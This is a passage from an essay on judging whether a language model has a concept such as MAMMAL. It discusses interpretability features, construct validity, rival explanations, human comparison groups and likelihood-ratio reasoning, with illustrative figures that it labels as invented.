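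Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that recovered features "fall far short of human concepts". Human concepts form hierarchies, combine systematically and stay stable across occasions and people, but the design of a language model doesn't require its features to have these properties. Shani therefore wants developers to build concepts into models from the start.

The argument from design is inconclusive, since training can produce a mechanism that a transformer's design doesn't require, as it did for binding variables. Shani's point about stability is more serious. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. In one case, only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Shani takes such results to mean that much of the recovered structure belongs to individual models. But the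 language model was the same each time and only the autoencoders' descriptions of it varied, so the result is more a reason to distrust the list of features than to think that the model's own concepts are unstable.

Other problems come from the tool. A longer list of directions may split one feature for mammals into features for sea mammals, pets and livestock. Researchers have described absorption, in which a general feature is inactive for a particular case because a narrower feature carries the information. A feature labelled "mammal" might then be inactive for whales, although the model represents them as mammals. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights and still got features that seemed interpretable by common measures. Persuasive examples are therefore not enough to show that training produced a concept.

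Researchers should treat a feature's label as a hypothesis about what the model distinguishes. A feature labeled "mammal" should respond to a pangolin and a newly described dax but not to a milkfish, and it should affect answers about milk and breathing in the right way. If these predictions hold for cases that were not used to choose the label, the model has the category as well as the researcher. If the feature also responds to penguins, the model may have a different category that overlaps with MAMMAL, and the evaluator should find its boundary.

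### What remains of the parrot claim

Grammatical tests had already cast doubt on the claim that a language model only stitches together familiar sequences of words. These interventions add direct evidence of other mechanisms, since stitching can't explain how a model represents a board it never saw, or why an average of its representations across several languages still works in translation.

Those mechanisms work alongside stored text and shallow cues, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum by one route, works out the last digit by another, and combines the two. To name the sport that Michael Jordan plays, it uses one route that favours sports in general and another that favours basketball. Studies of syllogisms have found a mechanism that follows the logical form. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content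 is plausible and can outweigh the first, so a model with a good method can still give a wrong answer.

The parrot claim could still be true of a particular sentence. A model might have a state for mammals and still produce "Whales are mammals" from storage, much as Blockhead looks up its replies. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate some of the mechanisms for recall from those for reasoning. They measured how much small changes to different weights affected the model's errors on average over many texts, then removed the weights that mattered only in a few cases. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

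An evaluator could try the same removal with mammals. If the model no longer produced "Whales are mammals" but still inferred, from a description of a dax, that it feeds its young milk, the sentence probably depended on stored facts that the inference didn't need. This wouldn't show that the model had memorised the sentence as a string, because the removal also damages factual recall that doesn't depend on exact wording. To tell a memorised string from a stored fact, the evaluator would have to ask about whales in several unfamiliar ways before the removal, then see which answers disappeared together.

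## A worked assessment of one concept

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot has the concept MAMMAL, and she can both question it and examine its weights. She should decide what counts as having the concept before she asks it anything, because once she has seen its answers, she will be tempted to choose a standard that they meet or miss.

### Before the first question

She has to say what she is testing for. Psychologists call an ability that nobody can measure directly a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 tests of language models for construct validity. About 78 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. What it takes to have MAMMAL is contested too, and no test will settle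 that, but she can write down which standard she is using. She chooses a demanding one, which requires the model to have an internal state that stands for mammals and to use it to sort unfamiliar animals, draw inferences about them and form new combinations. Where people disagree about a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what doesn't count, so she adds that reciting a definition of "mammal" doesn't count.

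She also needs a rival explanation detailed enough to predict something. "It's only a parrot" fits any answer the model might give. Melanie Mitchell describes a better one in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and an official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst suspected that Hans was reading the questioner's face. If so, Hans should fail when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he failed in both cases.

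For MAMMAL, the rival explanation might be that the model calls an animal a mammal when its description contains enough words like "fur", "milk" and "warm-blooded". If so, the model would wrongly call an invented bird a mammal if it had hair-like feathers, as kiwis do, and fed its chicks a kind of milk made in its throat, as pigeons do. The model would also fail to call an invented animal a mammal if its young "lick a fatty fluid that seeps from their mother's skin", as young platypuses do.

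The evaluator may need to consider more than one rival explanation. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill, helped by one puppet and pushed back by another, and then reached for the helper. The experimenters ruled out several other explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants chose the puppet that pushed the climber back. The argument continued, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The evaluator should therefore ask a sceptical colleague to propose rivals too, before she fixes the questions.

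### Choosing the animals and the people

Any test is a small sample of the questions someone could ask. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a score on questions drawn at random from some pool predicts the score on the rest of that pool, but not on other kinds of task. Bean and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the tests they reviewed relied at least partly on whatever items were easy to get. The evaluator should instead describe the pool first, then draw her items from it at random. Her pool might consist of invented animals of many shapes and habitats, half of them mammals, with cue words that sometimes help and sometimes mislead.

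Only about a third of the tests in that review compared models with people. Without a human score for comparison, a judge may apply the double standard that *Language Models as Models of Language* calls, in Cameron Buckner's word, "anthropofabulation". If adults who plainly have the concept get 90 per cent of the invented animals right, the errors of a model that gets 88 per cent are little reason to deny that it has the concept.

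The comparison is fair only if people and models take the same test. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates the web page for human participants and the prompt for the model from a single specification, so the instructions, questions and response options match closely. It compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning. On the text experiments, the best average match between a model's answers and people's was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Two halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.93, so disagreement among people explains little of the gap. Many of the questions had no right answer, and the score measures resemblance to people, so a model that knew more zoology than the participants would score lower.

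Wu and colleagues also found that a model's answers vary little when researchers repeat a question, so asking a chatbot the same question a hundred times is not like asking a hundred people.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers want to test people and models with the same procedure, while others want procedures suited to how each works. The evaluator can avoid choosing by giving both the people and the model one version of the test without worked examples and one with them. The examples should be about something else, such as vehicles, so that they explain the task without teaching the concept. She should then report how she found her participants and what they could look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for these details, along with the number of participants, their qualifications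 and any differences from the model's test.

Some researchers object to using human tests at all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for replacing them with tests developed for AI. Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warns that tests designed for people can overstate or understate a model's abilities, and recommends methods from research on animals. These researchers worry about what a score means in a system unlike us, and testing a human group can't settle that. In this assessment, the human results show whether the questions are clear and how often someone with the concept gets them wrong. What a pass means for the model depends on the rival explanations.

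### Running the tests

The evaluator asks for a definition first, because this takes almost no effort. Next she tests use, by having the model sort the invented animals and produce and edit examples. She then tests inference, including exceptions and reversed premises, and then whether the model can handle "mammal" in unfamiliar sentence structures. The internal tests come last because she has to know that the model answers correctly about daxes before she can tell whether suppressing a state made it answer wrongly.

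She should vary the wording throughout. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) paraphrases each prompt and also records the probability the model gives to the right answer. Asking for reasons also helps. When Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models simple grid puzzles, the models stated a correct rule for about 70 per cent of the puzzles they solved, while people stated the intended rule for about 90 per cent of theirs.

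Harder questions also need control questions. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) discusses a test of reasoning about beliefs that a model might fail only because it doesn't know what "transparent" implies. For the question about the animal whose mother's skin seeps a fatty fluid, the evaluator could check that the model understands the fluid is food.

Across many models, scores on the mammal tests should rise and fall together, apart from measurement error. They should also be distinguishable from scores on equally hard questions about, say, invented furniture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these properties convergent and discriminant validity. If the mammal scores merely track the furniture scores, the tests may be measuring how well a model follows instructions.

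### How much each result counts

A result counts in favour of the concept to the extent that it is more probable if the model has the concept than if it lacks it. In symbols:

odds after = odds before × P(result | has MAMMAL) / P(result | lacks MAMMAL)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its top line is the probability of the result if the model has the concept, and its bottom line is the probability of the same result if the model doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks, because evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. Courts face the same problem with forensic evidence, and the Royal Society's *The Use of Statistics in Legal Proceedings*, a primer for judges, also expresses the value of that evidence as a likelihood ratio.

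Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column shows the running total.

| Result | If it has MAMMAL | If it lacks MAMMAL | Likelihood ratio | Probability of MAMMAL afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definition | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Success on unseen items | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 76% |
| Successful intervention | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 95% |

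The definition is almost no evidence that the model has the concept, because a model without it would very probably give the same definition. The intervention is the strongest evidence, even though a model with the concept would fail it four times in ten. An evaluator without access to the weights can't run the intervention, and has to stop at a 76 per cent probability that the model has the concept.

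The final figure also depends on her starting probability. Someone who starts at 10 per cent ends at about 68 per cent on the same results, so she should report the ratios, which readers can apply to their own starting points. She can measure some of the probabilities instead of guessing them. For example, to find out how often the cue-word rival would pass, she can write a short program that answers from cue words and score it on her items.

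### Tests that aren't independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among models that lack the concept, those that pass the unseen items are no more likely than the rest to pass the intervention. This assumption is usually false. Suppose 1,000 models lack MAMMAL (the figures are again invented). Half have only stored phrases, and the other half have a broader pattern, roughly "warm, furry animal", that works for most mammals but not all.

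Of the 500 models with phrases, 25 pass the unseen items, as do 275 of the 500 with the broader pattern. That makes 300 in 1,000, the 0.30 in the table. Suppose the intervention succeeds for 2 per cent of the phrase models and 18 per cent of the others, which averages to the table's 0.10. Of the 300 models that passed the unseen items, 275 are of the broader kind, so about 50 of the 300 will pass the intervention too. The figure in the bottom line should therefore be 0.17 instead of 0.10, which lowers the ratio from 6 to 3.6 and the total from 95 to 92 per cent.

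The loss is much greater when two tests are nearly the same. If the evaluator ran a second batch of similar animals and counted another ratio of 3, her confidence would rise from 76 to 90 per cent. But a model that passed the first batch but lacks the concept would probably pass the second too. If its chance of doing so is 0.90, against 0.99 for a model with the concept, her confidence should rise only to 78 per cent. She would learn more from a test that challenges a different rival explanation.

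### When the model fails

When the model fails a test, she uses the probabilities of failing it. If the model fails the intervention after passing the other tests, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, and her estimate drops from 76 to 58 per cent. The drop is modest because interventions often fail for technical reasons, such as a probe that found the wrong direction. If the model fails the unseen items after giving a good definition, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, and her estimate drops from 51 to 13 per cent.

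That assumes that a model with the concept would rarely fail those items. If the wording was confusing enough that such a model would fail them 40 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for a model without the concept, the ratio is only a half, and her estimate drops to about 35 per cent.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a comparison with a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor reasonably looks for another explanation of her good marks. But if the other teachers had written their questions in a language she barely read, her failure would be little evidence about her arithmetic.

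### The same definition from a child

If a seven-year-old explains that a mammal is a warm-blooded animal that feeds its young milk, most people would conclude that she has the concept. The same words from a chatbot raise the evaluator's confidence that it has the concept only from 50 to 51 per cent. The other possible explanations for the answer are different for a chatbot than for a child, so treating the two differently need not be prejudice.

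Many children who have the concept MAMMAL couldn't define it, so we can suppose that a child who has it would give this definition half the time. A child without the concept has hardly any way to produce the definition, so we can put that probability at 0.05. The ratio is 10, which raises even odds that the child has the concept to a probability of 91 per cent. The child's definition is stronger evidence than the model's, even though the child was less likely to give it. A language model without the concept could still have the sentence from its training text, which is why the corresponding probability for the model is 0.90.

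If the child's teacher had drilled the class on that sentence the day before, the chance that a child without the concept would say it might rise to 0.40, which would lower the ratio to 1.25 and the probability to 56 per cent. A good teacher would then ask about an animal the class hadn't discussed, much as the evaluator does.

Mancoridis and colleagues observe that people readily apply this caution to other programs. When a program is good at finding disease in X-rays, nobody credits it with understanding vision. Fluent language makes it feel more natural to interpret a program as we would a human, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation.

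### RED and PRIME NUMBER

The rival explanation also changes with the concept. Suppose the evaluator counts the model as having RED only if it can recognise red things by sight, but tests it only in text, even though it accepts images. The model defines red as the colour of blood and ripe tomatoes, and correctly infers that an invented scarlet beetle is red and therefore not green all over. A model that had learned only how colour words relate to one another would do nearly as well, so unseen items like the beetle are little evidence that the model has RED. They would be much stronger evidence if her standard for RED were inferential role alone.

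To test recognition she needs pictures, including blue tomatoes and red objects in odd lighting, so that the model can't answer from the name of the object. She must also check what input the model receives. People see the puzzles Mitchell's group used as coloured grids, but in the text version red is the digit 2. One model explained a puzzle using the numerical properties of the digits, which a person looking at colours couldn't have done.

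The concept PRIME NUMBER covers whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. This definition gives a method for classifying every number, and applying it doesn't require sight. It also means a model can be tested on an unlimited supply of numbers it hasn't seen, each with a certain answer. A plausible rival explanation for a model's correct answers is that it remembers the small primes and uses shortcuts for the rest, such as rejecting even numbers and multiples of 3 and 5. Such a model would probably accept 1,022,117 as prime, although it equals 1,009 × 1,013. Familiar exam questions wouldn't reveal this error. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them doesn't predict success with larger numbers.

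The evaluator should turn off any tool that could test for primes and let the model work at length. Few adults could classify 1,022,117 in their heads, so she would learn very little from a wrong quick answer. The model also doesn't have to work as a person would. Using addition as their example, Millière and Rathkopf argue that a general method counts as competence even if no human uses it, but that a giant table of memorised answers doesn't.

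This table starts again from even odds and uses the same definition result, 0.95 against 0.90, for each concept. The figures are invented.

| Concept | Main rival explanation | Chance of passing the unseen items, with and without the concept | Probability after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMMAL | Cue words or a rough pattern of mammal traits | 0.90 and 0.30 | 76% |
| RED, including recognition by sight | Relations among colour words | 0.90 and 0.80 | 54% |
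| PRIME NUMBER | Remembered primes and shortcuts | 0.90 and 0.01 | 99% |

### Reporting a verdict for each standard

A single figure for MAMMAL hides which parts of the chosen standard the model met. The evaluator should therefore report each standard separately, including any she didn't test. Her report might look like this, with invented results:

| Standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 88 of 100 invented animals right (people: 90). The model caught 5 of its 12 mistakes on rereading. | Largely met. She didn't test whether it learns from its mistakes. |
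| Representation | Suppressing the mammal state changed answers about milk and breathing, and left answers about habitat alone. | Probably met |
| Inferential role | 85% right (people: 89%) | Met for the inferences tested |
| Recombination | 70% right (people: 88%), and 71% with an invented class in place of "mammal" | Undecided, because the sentence structures caused the difficulty |
| Answerability | Not tested | None |

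She should report the uncertainty in each score. With 100 animals and a score of 88, the standard error is about 3 points, so the two-point gap on sorting could easily be due to chance. Only 16 per cent of the tests Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Common errors

Judges often change the standard once they know the result. A sceptic may dismiss a pass because the model has never touched a whale, while an enthusiast may excuse a failure because the model gave an excellent definition. Either standard could be reasonable, but its defender should have proposed it before the test. A dated copy of the plan makes the change easy to spot.

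Another error is to generalise from one concept to all of them. People write a lot about mammals, so a model may have the concept MAMMAL but lack the concept of an obscure legal category. The potemkin rates also differed widely between literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Generalising from one model to all models is just as risky. Wu and colleagues found that larger and more recent models generally matched people better, so a verdict should name the model, its version and the settings.

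Judges also mistake the effect of a particular wording for the absence of a concept. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites an analysis of an early ChatGPT in which slight rewording changed between 20 and 40 per cent of its answers. A judge who sees a model fail with one wording should try several more, give them all to people as well, and use the average result, because counting only the wording that worked would be the same mistake in the model's favour.
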